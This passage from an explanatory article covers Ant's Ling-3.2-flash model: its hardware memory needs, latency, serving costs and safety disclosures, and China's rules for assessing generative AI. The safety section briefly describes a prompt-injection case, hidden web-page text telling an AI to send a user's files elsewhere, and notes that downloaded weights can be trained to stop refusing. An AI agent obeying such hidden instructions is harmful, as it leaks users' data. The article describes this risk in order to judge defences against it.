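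A small loss from compression can matter more on long tasks, where errors compound from step to step. Ant's comparison doesn't include long agent tasks or images, so it doesn't show how well a compressed Ling-3.2-flash would perform in its main uses.

#### From eight chips to four

TechNode reports that the smaller files let Ant run Ling-3.1-flash on four Hopper GPUs instead of eight. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia data-centre chips. The amount of memory depends on the card, and the published accounts don't name the one Ant used.

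| Memory per card | Total for four cards | Left after loading 292 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 320 GB | 28 GB |
| 96 GB | 384 GB | 92 GB |
| 141 GB | 564 GB | 272 GB |

The remaining space must hold the records of earlier tokens for every active request, along with temporary results. If the model had ten MLA layers (a guess) and each needed 1.15 gigabytes for a million tokens, as estimated earlier, one full-length request would take 11.5 gigabytes. The space left on four 80-gigabyte cards could then hold two such requests at most. As 杨 notes, the actual hardware requirement depends on input length, the number of simultaneous requests and how the service is set up.

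Even the compressed model needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has, but only slightly more than the uncompressed Ling-3.0-flash, whose 124 billion parameters take about 248 gigabytes at two bytes each. inclusionAI's example for running Ling-3.0-flash also uses four GPUs.

#### How fast was it?

Ant measured an average wait of 604 milliseconds for the first token and 3.28 milliseconds between later tokens on eight Hopper cards. The simulated customer requests averaged 25,470 input tokens and 224 output tokens, according to 凤凰网科技, so a typical reply would take about 1.3 seconds.

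The wait was only 604 milliseconds because the service had already stored 76% of the tokens from earlier requests and had to process only about 6,100 new ones. Without stored input, the wait could have been around 2.5 seconds. A million new tokens at the same rate would take more than a minute and a half. That is a rough estimate, because part of the 604 milliseconds may be a fixed delay and full attention slows down as the input grows.

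The 3.28-millisecond interval relied partly on speculative decoding, in which a small, fast component predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. If a pass took 10 milliseconds and produced three tokens, the average interval would be 3.3 milliseconds, although the three would arrive together. The method works best on predictable text, such as standard computer code. Ant also saved time by combining calculation steps, so that fewer intermediate results had to be written to memory and read back.

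In a separate test by Ant, four Hopper cards could complete 1.36 requests per second with inputs of about 8,500 tokens and outputs of about 800. Besides the 70-millisecond limit on gaps between tokens, Ant required half of the requests to receive their first token within three seconds.

Based on that result, four cards working at full capacity all day would process about a billion input tokens and 94 million output tokens. Buying the same amount of Ling-3.1-flash through OpenRouter's API instead of running the model would cost about $384 at the normal price with no stored input. Spread over 96 card-hours, that is $4 per hour for each card, or $1 with the 75% discount.

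Running the model on its own cards would save a company money only if the cards stayed busy day and night and cost less per hour than that, including electricity and staff. At a quarter of full use, the break-even cost at the normal price also falls to $1. Many companies would do better with the API unless they need to keep their data in-house or change the model.

### What has Ant disclosed about safety?

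Ant's launch entry and guide for Ling-3.2-flash don't describe its training data, safety tests or safeguards against misuse. Ant may have run safety tests, but a customer can't judge from these documents how the model responds to dangerous requests or to instructions hidden in an image.

Hidden instructions matter because Ant promotes the model for agent work. A web page might contain small text telling any AI that reads it to send the user's files to another address. An agent that followed these instructions could do damage even if the user hadn't asked for anything harmful.

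Keeping the weights private gives Ant some control that it doesn't have over Ling-3.2-air. It can filter requests, block accounts and correct faults for every user at once. Once people have a model's weights, they can run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. But outside researchers can examine a downloaded model more thoroughly, and Ant can't change it without their knowledge.

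Chinese law requires some checks before a public launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also require training data to come from lawful sources. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

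China's cybersecurity standards committee set out how to do the assessment in a 2024 technical document. In that version, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

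The standard mainly covers the content of answers, including political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. Passing it would therefore be little evidence of whether an agent can resist hidden instructions or help someone break into a computer system. Ant's launch entry and guide don't mention an assessment or a registration for Ling-3.2-flash, but this isn't evidence that Ant skipped them.

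The *Ling-3.0-flash Evaluation Explorer*, which its publisher calls independent, covers a smaller relative of Ling-3.2-flash. It contains 845 records, 680 of them completed responses, from 12 phases of testing through a free OpenRouter service. The tests cover security, reasoning, tool use, long inputs, different languages and reliability. The largest controlled experiment was about how much reasoning to allow the smaller model.

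The publisher removed all message contents from the public records. That avoids spreading harmful prompts and answers, but readers can't check whether the attacks were realistic or whether the publisher judged the responses correctly. The project tested a text model with less than a quarter of Ling-3.2-flash's parameters, so its results don't show how the larger model handles instructions hidden in images.
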